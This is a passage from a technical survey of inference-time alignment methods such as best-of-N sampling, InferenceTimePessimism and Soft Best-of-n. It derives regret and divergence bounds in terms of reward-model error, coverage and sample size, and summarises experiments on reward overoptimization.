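A smaller M reduces the number of attempts needed but clips the largest weights. If E_M is the mean excess of the weights over M, N attempts give a total variation error of at most E_M + exp(−N(1 − E_M)/M). The first term is the probability lost to clipping, which does not depend on N. The second bounds the chance that all N attempts fail, and it shrinks as N grows.

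### The normalisation step of InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues combine chi-squared weights with rejection sampling in an algorithm they call InferenceTimePessimism:

1. Draw N responses from the reference model and score them.
2. Find the threshold λ̂ at which the average of max{(r̂(y_i) − λ̂)/β, 0} over the batch equals one.
3. Draw fresh responses and accept each with probability equal to its weight divided by M = (R − λ̂)/β. If none of N attempts succeeds, return one more draw from the reference model.

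Step 2 takes little computation beyond sorting the scores. We first solve for the threshold using all the scores, as if no weight were cut off at zero. If the solution is above the lowest score, we drop that score and solve again. With scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 and β = 0.1, the first two solutions are 0.45 and 0.533, each above the lowest remaining score. The third is 0.55, which is below both remaining scores, so the search ends. The responses scoring 0.6 and 0.9 get weights of 0.5 and 3.5, and the other two get zero. A policy that chose among the four in proportion to these weights would pick the top response with probability 0.875, compared with 0.935 under exponential weights.

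The threshold λ̂ depends on the same scores that enter the average, so a concentration bound for a threshold fixed in advance does not apply to it. The average at λ̂ is exactly one by construction, whatever the true mean is. Huang and colleagues therefore prove a bound that holds for all thresholds at once. Write Φ(λ) for the true mean weight at threshold λ and Φ̂(λ) for the batch average. For any fixed γ ≥ 0, with probability at least 1 − δ, every λ between −γ and R − γ satisfies

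max{(7/8)·Φ(λ) − Φ̂(λ), Φ̂(λ) − (9/8)·Φ(λ)} ≤ 1/8 + 12·((R + γ)/β)·ln(60R/(βδ))/N.

The proof applies Bernstein's inequality at each point of a grid with spacing β/15 and takes a union bound over the grid. Moving the threshold by less than one grid step changes any weight by at most 1/15, which the term 1/8 absorbs. The factors 7/8 and 9/8 come from splitting the square root in Bernstein's inequality into a small multiple of Φ and a term in 1/N.

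Now set γ = β, which covers every value that λ̂ can take, and write ε_N for the last term of the bound. Since Φ̂(λ̂) = 1, the true mean weight at λ̂ lies between 7/9 − (8/9)·ε_N and 9/7 + (8/7)·ε_N. The published proof has a plus sign in the lower limit and claims a range of 1/2 to 3/2 once ε_N ≤ 1/4. At that value the upper limit is 11/7, slightly above 3/2. Requiring ε_N ≤ 3/16 repairs the argument, and the sample size becomes

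N ≥ 64·((R + β)/β)·ln(60R/(βδ)),

with 64 in place of the published 48. For R = 1, β = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 this is 6,613 samples.

Many of those samples are unnecessary. The batch average can only fall as the threshold rises, so it is enough to check the two fixed thresholds at which the true mean weight is 3/2 and 1/2. If the batch average is above one at the first and below one at the second, λ̂ must lie between them. Applying Bernstein's inequality at these two thresholds gives 461 samples for the same guarantee and removes the logarithm of R/β. The grid is still useful for fitted quantities that lack this monotonicity.

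An error of up to half in the mean weight does little harm here, because rejection sampling depends only on the ratios between weights. Dividing max{(r̂ − λ̂)/β, 0} by its true mean Φ(λ̂) gives the exact chi-squared weights for a penalty of β·Φ(λ̂). The algorithm therefore samples from a policy of the intended form with a penalty between 0.5 and 1.5 times the intended one, which is accurate enough for the bound on its regret. The sampling step needs few attempts compared with the estimation step. With M at most 11 and a mean weight of at least 1/2, 66 attempts contain an acceptance with probability at least 0.95.

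In the experiments, Huang and colleagues used the same N responses to compute λ̂ and to run the rejection sampling. This breaks the assumption that, once the weights are fixed, the candidates are independent draws from the reference model. The uniform bound does not fix this because it covers only the value of λ̂, not the acceptance step. The effect is probably small, because λ̂ is a single number fitted to thousands of responses. Reuse also helps the procedure accept a response, because the weights in the batch sum to exactly N, which limits the chance of accepting nothing to at most exp(−N/M). When N is much larger than M, the result is close to choosing from the batch with probabilities proportional to the weights.

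### Soft Best-of-n

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyzes a method that makes this choice directly, with exponential weights. It draws N candidates and returns candidate i with probability

exp(r̂(y_i)/β) / Σ_j exp(r̂(y_j)/β).

The method approaches best-of-N as β approaches zero, and a single draw from the reference model as β grows. The denominator is N times an estimate of the normalising constant computed from the same candidates the method chooses among.

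Write w for the correctly normalised exponential weights. The probability that the method returns y equals its target probability π_ref(y | x)·w(y) multiplied by

E[N/(w(y) + w(y₁) + … + w(y_{N−1}))],

where the other N − 1 candidates are fresh draws with mean weight one. The function 1/x is convex, so by Jensen's inequality this factor is at least 1/(1 + (w(y) − 1)/N). Averaging the logarithm over the target policy gives a bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target to the output distribution:

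divergence ≤ ln(1 + Var(w)/N) ≤ Var(w)/N.

The bound on the divergence shrinks at rate 1/N, but the variance that multiplies this rate can be very large. For scores in [0,1], the variance is at most sinh²(1/(2β)), which is 1.4 at β = 0.5, 37 at β = 0.2 and 5,506 at β = 0.1. It reaches 5,506 when about one response in 22,000 scores 1 and the rest score 0, and guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 then takes about 550,000 samples. For uniform scores, the variance at β = 0.1 is only 4, and 64 samples guarantee a divergence of at most 0.061.

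By the worst-case bound, the divergence is at most ε whenever β ≥ 1/ln(1 + 4Nε). Selection is sharper when β is smaller, but the smallest β that meets this condition falls slowly as N grows. For ε = 0.1 it is 0.30 at N = 64, 0.17 at N = 1,024 and 0.12 at N = 8,192. The bound gives no guarantee for best-of-N itself, where β is zero. In the paper's example with three possible responses, best-of-N needs around 50 samples to come close to the best trade-off between score and divergence, while Soft Best-of-n can approach it with fewer if β is not too small.

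The expected score also converges at a rate of 1/N. If no weight exceeds B, the factor above is at least N/(N + B − 1) for every response. For scores in [0,1], the expected learned score therefore falls short of the target policy's by a fraction of at most

(B − 1)/(N + B − 1).

With uniform scores and β = 0.1, B is 10, and the shortfall is at most 12 percent at N = 64 and 0.9 percent at N = 1,024. With B near 22,026, the bound at N = 64 is 99.7 percent, so it is almost uninformative.

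These rates hold even though the average weight in a batch typically misses its expectation by order 1/√N. If the weights have variance 4 and N = 64, the average's standard deviation is 0.25. When the average is too high, every selection probability in that batch is too low by about the same proportion, and vice versa. The output distribution averages over all possible batches, so these errors cancel to first order and leave a bias of order Var(w)/N, here about 0.06. A high-probability bound has to hold for a single batch, where the errors don't cancel, so its error shrinks only as 1/√N.

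*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* also claims that the total variation distance to the target cannot shrink faster than 1/√N, and concludes that the 1/N rate for the divergence is the best possible. This claim conflicts with the paper's own lower bound on the output probabilities, which limits the distance to at most (B − 1)/(N + B − 1). For example, if two responses are equally likely, with scores of 0 and 1, and β = 1, the distance is 0.231 at N = 1, 0.116 at N = 2 and 0.053 at N = 4, roughly halving each time N doubles. For bounded scores and a fixed β, the divergence eventually falls like 1/N², so the published bound, though valid, is loose.

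When scores have no fixed range, B may be infinite and the argument for the expected score fails, but the bound on the divergence still holds. If the scores are sub-Gaussian with parameter s, the variance of the weights is at most exp(2s²/β²) − 1. This bound is 6.4 when s = β = 0.1, but 2,980 when β is halved to 0.05. The Donsker-Varadhan inequality then limits the gap in expected score to s′·√(2D), where D is the divergence and s′ is the sub-Gaussian parameter under the output distribution. If s′ stays bounded as N grows, the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N.

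Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, extend Soft Best-of-n to several models. They draw candidates from one language model and choose among them by a weighted sum of reward-model scores and log-probabilities under the different models. The divergence still falls as 1/N, but this rate is little reassurance when the weights differ greatly, as they can for long replies, whose log-probabilities vary widely. For example, if the reference model's exponent in the target changes from 1 to 0.5, two replies whose log-probabilities differ by 20 get weights that differ by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, before any reward is included.

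If there are no ties and percentiles replace the scores, the normalising constant is known in advance, because percentiles are always uniform. Wang and colleagues describe Best-of-Poisson, a method by Khalaf and colleagues that runs best-of-N with N drawn from a Poisson distribution. If the mean of N is ν, the winner's percentile q has density ν·exp(−ν(1 − q)), apart from a probability of exp(−ν) that N is zero. This is the exponential weighting with β = 1/ν. At β = 0.1, the method takes ten draws on average and doesn't need to estimate any constant. But the weights depend only on a response's rank, so the method ignores the size of the gaps between scores.

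### Sampling one step at a time

The variance of the weights can grow exponentially with the length of the response. Suppose a response consists of 100 independent parts, its score is the sum of their scores, and the weights for each part have a variance of 0.1. The weight of the whole response is the product of the 100 weights, and its variance is 1.1¹⁰⁰ − 1, or about 13,800. If a developer could instead score each part separately and choose it from 64 candidates, the total divergence would be at most 0.16, and this would take about as much computation as generating 64 full responses.

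The parts of real text are not independent, so step-by-step sampling needs a value function, which gives the expected weight of the finished response given what the model has written so far. Rohatgi and colleagues show that rejection sampling at every step still produces the target distribution if these values are exact. The number of draws needed then depends on the largest density ratio of a single step, which can be 2 when the ratio for a whole response of length T is 2^T.

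When the values are estimated, small errors quickly accumulate across tokens. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the reference model writes the tokens a, b and c with equal probability, and the target policy excludes any response that contains c. The estimated values are too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the last token is a, and exact otherwise. At ε = 0.1, each step then writes a with probability 0.524 instead of 0.5. The output distribution differs from the target by 0.19 in total variation for responses of 100 tokens and by 0.55 for 1,000 tokens. Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB, a random walk that sometimes deletes the last token and tries again. Its long-run distribution over finished responses is proportional to the target even when the intermediate values are wrong.

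The other difficulty is setting the acceptance level. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for language models and diffusion models. For scores in [0,1] at β = 0.1, a level that is safe for every possible value can require up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, proposals per generation step. The method instead trains a baseline, a function that predicts from the current state how high the logarithm of the value is likely to go. The sampler accepts a proposal with probability exp(log-value − baseline), capped at one, so an unpromising state no longer causes thousands of rejections.

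The baseline may be too low for a share δ of proposals, and capping their acceptance probability distorts the output. If the log-values at each step are sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, the total variation error per step is at most of order δ·exp(2σ·√(2·ln(1/δ))), excluding the error from learning the baseline. For σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, this expression equals 0.0021. The error adds up over the steps, so a thousand steps would need a much smaller δ.

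On mixtures of Gaussians in two dimensions, Madhow and colleagues matched best-of-N with 7 times fewer queries to the pretrained model and exact rejection sampling with 12.5 times fewer. On LLaDA, a diffusion language model, they saved 20 to 40 percent of the queries relative to best-of-N with a fixed prompt. The baseline's guarantee covers only the distance between the output and the policy defined by the estimated values. A separate bound covers the distance from that policy to the true target. In the same example, this bound multiplies the root of the summed squared errors in the log-values by half of e¹⁰, so guaranteeing a distance of 0.1 would require that root to be below 0.00001.

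## From the learned score to the expected true reward

Best-of-N selects the response with the highest learned score, but users benefit from its true reward. The gap between the score and the true reward depends on how accurate the scorer is and how strongly selection favours mis-scored responses.

### Fitting a reward model to m comparisons

Suppose developers use m human comparisons to choose r̂ from a class of K functions. The class contains r*, and each function's raw scores lie within an interval of width R. For each comparison, the developers take a new prompt, the reference model writes two responses independently, and an annotator picks one with the Bradley–Terry probability for the true rewards. The developers then choose the function that gives the recorded choices the highest probability.

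Comparisons carry information only about score gaps. Let D(r) be the mean squared difference between the gap r(y) − r(y′) and the true gap r*(y) − r*(y′), averaged over prompts and pairs of responses. With probability at least 1 − δ,

D(r̂) ≤ 8·(e^R + 2 + e^(−R))·ln(K/δ)/m.

The proof divides the likelihood of the m choices under a function r by their likelihood under r*. This ratio is a product of m independent factors. For Bradley–Terry probabilities, the square root of each factor has expectation at most 1 − D(r)/c, where c = 8·(e^R + 2 + e^(−R)), so the square root of the whole ratio has expectation at most exp(−m·D(r)/c). By Markov's inequality, this bound also holds for the probability that r fits the data at least as well as r*. If D(r) exceeds c·ln(K/δ)/m, that probability is below δ/K. By a union bound over the K functions, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function with D(r)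 above this threshold fits the data worse than r*, so the best-fitting function has D(r) at or below it.

The squared error shrinks as 1/m. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each function's average loss would give a rate of only 1/√m, because that bound doesn't use the fact that functions close to r* have almost the same loss as r* on every comparison.

The factor e^R appears because the size of a reward gap is hard to estimate when annotators almost always choose the same response. If the true gap is 5, they choose the worse response about once in 149 comparisons, and if it is 6, about once in 404. Distinguishing a gap of 5 from a gap of 6 therefore takes hundreds of comparisons. Distinguishing a gap of 0 from a gap of 1 is much easier, since the probability of choosing the better response rises from 0.5 to 0.73.

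The comparisons fix scores only up to a constant per prompt, so they cannot bound the squared reward error ε_RM² of the raw scores. A reward model that is 10 too high on every response to a prompt has a squared error of 100 there but still picks the right winner. We can therefore shift r̂ on each prompt until its mean error is zero, without changing the winner or the score gaps. The average of ε_RM² over prompts then equals D(r̂)/2.

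For R = 4, a million functions and δ = 0.05, the average ε_RM² is at most 238/m after rescaling the rewards to [0,1]. Reducing this bound to 0.0001 takes 2.4 million comparisons, or about 31 million for R = 8.

These figures are for a small class. For a neural network with a billion 16-bit parameters, ln K is about 11 billion, and the same formula would require more than 10¹⁵ comparisons. The bound is useful for its rate in m, but it can't certify a real reward model. It also assumes that annotators choose according to r*. If they favour long answers regardless of quality, r̂ converges to their preferences instead of r*, and more comparisons do not remove the difference.

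### From the average error to the winner's error

The squared reward error is an average over the reference model's responses, but the winner comes from a different distribution. Write w(y) for the density ratio of best-of-N to the reference model. Changing the distribution in the expectation and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_BoN|r̂ − r*| = E_ref[w·|r̂ − r*|] ≤ √(E_ref[w²])·√(ε_RM²) ≤ √(N·ε_RM²).

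The last step holds because w has mean one and never exceeds N.

With ε_RM² = 0.0001, the scorer's typical error on the reference model's responses is 0.01. The expected error on the selected response can be as large as 0.08 at N = 64 and 0.32 at N = 1,000. For continuous scores, the mean of w² is N²/(2N − 1), which lowers these limits to 0.057 and 0.22, but both still grow as √N.

The bound can be fairly close to the actual error. In the earlier example, one response in 100 has a flaw that earns it a score of 1 instead of 0, so ε_RM² is 0.01. At N = 64, the expected error is 0.47, and the bound is 0.8, or 0.57 in the sharper form.

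To keep the winner's expected error below t, N·ε_RM² must stay below t². By the learning bound, the number of comparisons m must therefore grow in proportion to N. In the example with R = 4 and t = 0.1, that is about 23,800 comparisons for each unit of N, or 1.5 million at N = 64 and 24 million at N = 1,000. Because the square root is concave, these figures apply to the error averaged over prompts, but the error on a single prompt can be larger.

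The proportionality arises because best-of-N typically returns a response from around the top 1/N of the reference model's distribution, and m comparisons contain only about 2m/N responses from that region. With 100,000 comparisons and N = 1,000, the training data contain about 200 such responses.

### Three sources of regret

A small error on the winner does not make the winner good, because the batch may have contained nothing better. Huang and colleagues therefore measure regret against a comparison policy π* with high true reward. How hard π* is to match depends on its coverage, which they measure in two ways:

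- Average coverage C is the mean density ratio of π* to the reference model over the responses that π* produces.
- Uniform coverage C_∞ is the largest density ratio of π* for any response.

Lower values mean that the reference model covers π* better. C is never larger than C_∞ and can be far smaller. Suppose π* behaves like the reference model, except that one response has probability 10⁻⁶ under π* and 10⁻¹² under the reference model. Then C is about 2 and C_∞ is 10⁶.

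The proof of their upper bound introduces an imitation of π* that has to choose from the same N candidates as best-of-N. It runs rejection sampling on them with density ratios clipped at a level M, and it returns the first candidate if it accepts none. The regret of best-of-N then splits into three parts:

1. The true reward lost by replacing π* with its imitation, which is at most R times their total variation distance.
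2. The amount by which r̂ underrates the imitation's response.
3. The amount by which r̂ overrates the winner.

There is no fourth part for the learned scores themselves, because the winner has the highest score in the batch and so never scores lower than the imitation's choice. Bounding the first part with the rejection-sampling result from the previous section, and the other two by Cauchy–Schwarz, gives

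regret ≤ R·(E_M + exp(−N(1 − E_M)/M)) + 2·√(C·ε_RM²) + √(N·ε_RM²).

E_M is again the mean excess of the density ratios over M, and the bound holds for every M with E_M ≤ 1/2. Huang and colleagues' published version has an unnecessary additional term of ε_RM/2. Since E_M is at most C/(4M), we can choose the best M for each N.

For R = 1, C = 16 and ε_RM² = 0.0001, the three parts are:

| N | Good responses missed | Error on the imitation | Error on the winner | Bound on the regret |
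|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| 256 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| 1,024 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| 8,192 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

The bound is lowest near N = 240. At smaller N, the batch too often lacks the responses that make π* good. As N grows past 240, the harm from selecting responses the scorer overrates outweighs the benefit of extra candidates.

The theorem that Huang and colleagues state is simpler but leaves out constant factors. It says that once N is at least of order C·ln(R/ε_RM), the regret is at most of order

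R·C·ln(R/ε_RM)/N + √(N·ε_RM²).

Choosing N of order (R·C·ln(R/ε_RM)/ε_RM)^(2/3) balances the two terms and gives a regret of order (R·C·ε_RM²·ln(R/ε_RM))^(1/3). For fixed coverage and range, the regret is of order ε_RM^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

The missing constants matter when choosing N. If we set both to 1 in the example, the formula gives 1.23 at N = 64, which is more than the largest possible regret, and its minimum of 0.37 is near N = 600 instead of 240.

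When uniform coverage is also small, best-of-N does much better. Setting M = C_∞ clips nothing, so the first part shrinks to R·exp(−N/C_∞) and the factor 2 in the second part drops to about 1. With C_∞ = C = 16, the bound at N = 64 falls from 0.43 to 0.14. For N of order C_∞·ln(R/ε_RM), the regret is of order √(C_∞·ε_RM²·ln(R/ε_RM)), which shrinks almost in proportion to ε_RM.

### Why no choice of N removes the problem

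Huang and colleagues prove that the ε_RM^(2/3) rate is the best that best-of-N can guarantee from average coverage, apart from logarithmic factors.

In one example, the scorer is perfect but the batch is too small. Suppose a fraction 1/(4N²) of the reference model's responses have true reward 1 and the rest have 0. The comparison policy gives a rewarded response with probability 1/(2N) and otherwise behaves like the reference model. Its average coverage is about 2. Best-of-N finds a rewarded response with probability at most 1/(4N), so its regret is at least 1/(4N).

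Best-of-N can do worse than a single sample from the reference model if the batch is too large for the scorer's accuracy. Suppose a fraction 1/N of responses are worse than the rest by √N·ε_RM in true reward, but the scorer ranks them slightly higher. The mean squared reward error is then about ε_RM². The batch contains at least one of these responses with probability above 0.63, and best-of-N selects one whenever it does. Its expected true reward is therefore about 0.6·√N·ε_RM lower than that of a single sample. At N = 64 and ε_RM = 0.01, the difference is about 0.05.

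If N is below ε_RM^(−2/3), regret in the first example is at least a quarter of ε_RM^(2/3). If N is larger, regret in the second example is at least about 0.6 times ε_RM^(2/3). Even a developer who knew ε_RM exactly could not choose an N that keeps regret below these bounds in both examples.

Some regret is unavoidable for every algorithm. Huang and colleagues show that for any algorithm and any coverage level C* from 16 up to the largest that any policy has, there are true rewards and a comparison policy with coverage at most C* for which the regret is at least

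¼·√(C*·ε_RM²).

The proof assumes that the scorer gives every response the same score, and considers how far the algorithm's output distribution is from the reference model. If it is far, some true rewards make the algorithm worse than the reference model. If it is close, other true rewards make a more distant policy better than the algorithm. The algorithm cannot tell which true rewards apply because it has access only to the learned scores. One weakness of the proof is that the true rewards it constructs can fall outside [0,R], the range the upper bounds assume.

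### A rule that reaches the better rate

InferenceTimePessimism, the rejection sampler with chi-squared weights from the previous section, matches the lower bound up to a constant. Its penalty for a policy π with average coverage C_π is β·(C_π − 1)/2, so it directly limits C_π, which increases the scorer's error.

The regret of the policy that maximizes the penalized score takes only a few lines to bound. Call this policy π_β and its coverage C_β. The scorer underrates π* by at most √C·ε_RM and overrates π_β by at most √C_β·ε_RM, both by Cauchy–Schwarz. Because π_β is optimal for the penalized objective, the expected learned score of π* exceeds that of π_β by at most β(C − C_β)/2. Adding these up and taking the worst possible C_β gives

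regret ≤ √C·ε_RM + β·C/2 + ε_RM²/(2β).

This equals 2·√(C·ε_RM²) at β = ε_RM/√C. In the example, that is 0.08, compared with 0.33 for best-of-N at its best N. The lower bound for any algorithm is 0.01.

The difference comes from how each rule treats rare flawed responses. Suppose one response in 10,000 has a learned score of 1 and a true reward of 0, and all others have a correct score of 0.5, so that ε_RM² is again 0.0001. With the chosen β of 0.0025, the chi-squared policy returns a flawed response 2 percent of the time, however large N becomes. Best-of-N does so 0.6 percent of the time at N = 64 but 63 percent at N = 10,000. A policy with exponential weights and the same β would return a flawed response almost every time, and would need β above about 0.09 to reduce this to 2 percent. Huang and colleagues point out that exponential weights can fail to achieve the better rate for every choice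 of β.

The better rate takes more computation. The theorem of Huang and colleagues requires on the order of R·√C/ε_RM samples, ignoring logarithms, which is 400 in the example. The number is much higher with explicit constants, where the two-threshold argument from the previous section shows that about 37,000 responses keep the effective penalty between 0.5 and 1.5 times its target with probability 0.999, and about 5,500 further attempts are enough to accept a response with the same probability. The total regret is then at most about 0.092. Some of this computation is unavoidable, because Huang and colleagues also show that any algorithm using N samples, with N below about 1/ε_RM, can be forced to a regret of order 1/N.

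Choosing the best β requires knowing C and ε_RM, which developers usually don't know. But a poor choice of β does less harm than a poor choice of N, because for a fixed β the guarantee does not get worse as N increases. The paper calls this property scaling-monotonic. It applies to the guarantee and not to every run, so true quality may still fall as N increases if it starts above the guaranteed level.

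### Experiments with up to 8,192 candidates

Huang and colleagues compared the two rules on GSM8K, on the college mathematics and chemistry questions of the MMLU benchmark, and on 512 harder problems from the MATH dataset. For each prompt and reference model they generated about 20,000 responses at temperature 1 and resampled batches of up to 8,192 from them, usually 50 times. The true reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

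They used four reward models, the smallest being OASST with 1.4 billion parameters and the largest ArmoRM, which is based on Llama-3-8B. On GSM8K, OASST was the weakest scorer and ArmoRM the strongest. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single sample:

| Reference model | OASST, best-of-8,192 | OASST, InferenceTimePessimism | ArmoRM, best-of-8,192 | ArmoRM, InferenceTimePessimism |
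|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | +0.3 | +5.9 | +4.8 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | +5.2 | +30.5 | +29.7 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | +4.2 | +63.7 | +53.2 |

With OASST, best-of-N made all four reference models less accurate than a single sample, while InferenceTimePessimism did not. The drop is due to overoptimization, in which accuracy rises and then falls as N grows. The standard errors are between 0.8 and 2.0 points.

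With ArmoRM, best-of-N did at least as well as InferenceTimePessimism everywhere. Three of the differences are about one standard error, but for Mistral-7B best-of-N was ahead by 10.5 points. On MATH with Mistral-7B, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 20 percent with OASST and raised it by 102 percent with ArmoRM, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 10 and 91 percent, respectively. On MMLU the standard errors are 5 to 10 points, too large to separate the two rules in most cases.

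The comparison favours InferenceTimePessimism because the tables report it at its best β but best-of-N at a fixed N of 8,192. When Huang and colleagues also tuned N, the two rules performed about equally well. In these experiments, InferenceTimePessimism therefore protects a developer who has chosen N too large for the scorer, but does not reach higher peak performance.

They attribute this to pass-or-fail rewards being the favourable case for best-of-N. The natural comparison policy returns only correct answers, in the same proportions as the reference model. If the reference model's pass rate is p, every correct answer has a density ratio of 1/p and every wrong one a ratio of 0, so average and uniform coverage are both 1/p. A pass rate of 1 in 16 gives the case above where the bound for best-of-64 was 0.14 instead of 0.43. A reward that also graded the quality of the proof could make the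 two kinds of coverage differ, but none of the experiments with checkable answers uses one. A smaller test on 128 open-ended prompts from AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, was too noisy to distinguish the rules.

The mean squared error also doesn't show whether the response ArmoRM scores highest is correct. For one GSM8K problem, Huang and colleagues plotted ArmoRM's scores for Gemma-2-2B's responses and found that a correct response scored highest. With enough candidates, best-of-N always answers that problem correctly, even if many of the lower scores are wrong. In such a case, a penalty for moving away from the reference model only reduces accuracy.

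For the same reason, the numerical bounds would not have predicted these results. A scorer with a typical error of 0.3 on pass-or-fail rewards has ε_RM² = 0.09, so √(N·ε_RM²) exceeds 1 once N reaches 12. The theory explains why accuracy can fall as N grows, but an evaluator has to measure where the decline begins.

### Regret of smoothed selection

Soft Best-of-n, the version with exponential weights, is another way to reduce overoptimization. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, bound its regret against a policy that always returns a response with the highest true reward. Write C_r* for 1 divided by the probability that the reference model produces such a response, and C_r̂ for the same quantity with the highest learned score. Their bound is

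(√C_r̂ + √C_r*)·√T_β + 2R·√(½·ln(1 + (C_r̂ − 1)/N)) + β·ln C_r*.

T_β = β·ln E_ref[exp((r̂ − r*)²/β)] is a tilted version of the squared reward error that gives more weight to large errors. It is close to ε_RM² when β is large and approaches the largest squared error on any response as β goes to zero. In that limit, the formula becomes a bound for best-of-N itself.

Unlike the bound with √(N·ε_RM²), this one does not grow with N. A batch can only return a response that the reference model writes, and once N is large, best-of-N selects the response with the highest learned score, whose density ratio is at most C_r̂. But C_r̂ is very large for open-ended text, since the highest-scoring response is usually a single long reply that the reference model almost never writes. The bound also depends on the largest error, so a single possible response with a learned score of 1 and a true reward of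 0 makes the bound for best-of-N larger than R = 1, however rare that response is.

The second problem is avoidable. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz as above, to the exponentially weighted policy with coverage C_β and to the comparison policy, gives a bound with the ordinary squared error:

ε_RM·(√C_β + √C_r*) + R·√(½·ln(1 + (C_β − 1)/N)) + β·ln C_r*.

The middle term combines the earlier bound on the divergence of Soft Best-of-n with Pinsker's inequality, which limits the total variation distance to the square root of half the divergence. Smoothing helps because C_β can be far smaller than C_r̂. Suppose the learned scores are uniform on [0,1], ε_RM is 0.01 and one response in 16 has the highest true reward. At β = 0.01, C_β is 50 and the bound is 0.19 for N = 8,192. For best-of-N, the first term alone exceeds 1 whenever the top-scoring response has a probability below 1 in 10,000.

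Aminian and colleagues tested smoothing with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, using a language model to judge true quality. With Beaver-7B as the scorer, quality fell at large N, and smoothing reduced the decline. They found no comparable decline with ArmoRM, a stronger reward model.

In the version published at ICLR, Aminian and colleagues (2026) add lower bounds on the regret and replace both r̂ and r* by percentiles among the reference model's responses. If r̂ is an increasing transformation of r*, it ranks every response correctly and always picks the right winner. Its raw squared error can still be large, but its error in percentiles is zero, as it should be. The change conflicts with another part of the analysis, because percentiles are exactly uniform only if no single response has positive probability, and in that case C_r̂ is infinite.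 For a real language model, the percentiles are nearly uniform and C_r̂ is very large.

### Noise that protects the annotators

Random selection can also protect the privacy of the people whose comparisons trained the reward model. Someone who queries a best-of-N service many times could learn from the selected responses whether a particular comparison was in the training data. Differential privacy limits this risk by requiring that the probability of any output change by at most a factor of e^η when one person's data changes, where η is the privacy budget.

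*Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) adds independent Gumbel noise to each score and returns the candidate with the highest noisy score. This is equivalent to Soft Best-of-n with β equal to the noise scale. If one person's data can change any score by at most Δ, a scale of 2Δ/η satisfies the privacy requirement.

For reward errors that follow a Gaussian distribution, they bound the regret by a quantity of order

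β·C + ε_RM²/β + √(C·ε_RM²),

plus a term that vanishes as N grows. At β = ε_RM/√C, all three terms are equal, and the regret has the same order as the lower bound for any algorithm. The Gaussian assumption is important here, since it rules out rare large errors like those that defeated exponential weights in the earlier example.

When the privacy budget η is at least 2Δ√C/ε_RM, privacy requires no more noise than this best β already provides, and Jain and colleagues describe privacy as free. In their example, with ε_RM = 0.35, Δ = 0.1 and C = 2, the threshold is about 0.8. A developer with a larger budget must still add noise up to the best β, because reducing it to the minimum that privacy requires would increase the term ε_RM²/β and bring back overoptimization.

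The guarantee also requires an unrealistic number of candidates, on the order of exp((R + ε_RM)/β) up to a logarithmic factor. With R = 1, C = 16 and ε_RM = 0.01, as before, the best β is 0.0025, which requires about 10¹⁷⁵ candidates.

The paper's second algorithm, PrivITP, avoids this by adding Gaussian noise to both the threshold in InferenceTimePessimism and the scores used for rejection sampling. Its privacy loss depends on when the sampler accepts a response, not on N. With noise scale σ, the regret is of order √(C·(ε_RM² + R·σ)). Because ε_RM is squared and σ is not, even a little noise can outweigh the scorer's error. In the same example, setting σ = 0.01 raises this expression to 0.40, from 0.04 without noise.

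## From the learned ranking to the true win rate

Best-of-N uses only the order of the learned scores. Doubling or cubing every score leaves the winner unchanged, but it changes the squared reward error that the bounds for expected reward depend on. In a paper at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, Sriraman and Block therefore measure the scorer by its pairwise error and the selection rule by its true win rate against the reference model. Under these measures, best-of-N is close to optimal, whereas Huang and colleagues found it suboptimal for expected reward.

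### Pairwise error and squared error

For a reward function r, let φ_r(y, y′) be 1 if r(y) > r(y′), ½ if the two are equal and 0 otherwise. The pairwise error is

ε_pw = E|φ_r̂(y, y′) − φ_r*(y, y′)|,

where y and y′ are independent draws from the reference model. A reversed pair counts as 1, and a pair that ties under only one of the two functions counts as ½.

Either error can be small while the other is large. If true rewards are uniform on [0,1] and r̂ is one tenth of r*, every pair is in the right order and ε_pw is 0, but the squared reward error is 0.27. If true rewards are uniform between 0.50 and 0.51 and r̂ reverses their order within that interval, the squared error is only 0.00003, but ε_pw is 1. The squared error can also be small without ε_pw being small when some rewards are far apart. Sriraman and Block give an example in which half of the responses have the maximum reward and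 the rest are almost tied near zero. Small random errors in the scores keep ε_pw at 1/16 or more, however small the squared error.

They also argue that pairwise error fits the training data better, since annotators only compare responses. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) give an example where training recovers the correct order of responses but not the size of the reward differences. Suppose each training pair consists of the best of 8 responses under r* and an independent draw from the same model, with no ties. With unlimited data, Bradley–Terry training recovers the logarithm of the density ratio of best-of-8 to that model, up to a constant. For responses that the model rarely writes, this is 7·ln q plus a constant, where q is the response's percentile under r*. The score gap between the 90th and 99th percentiles is then 0.67, whether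 the true rewards there differ by 0.001 or by 1,000.

### The upper bound on win-rate regret

Suppose a policy π makes no response more than M times as likely as the reference model does. Its true win rate and its win rate under the learned scores then differ by at most

E_ref[w(y)·|φ_r̂(y, y′) − φ_r*(y, y′)|] ≤ M·ε_pw,

where w is the density ratio of π. Best-of-N satisfies the condition with M = N.

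A comparison policy π* may have much larger density ratios on a few responses. The excess-density divergence measures how much probability lies above a cap M:

E_M(π*) = E_ref[max(w*(y) − M, 0)].

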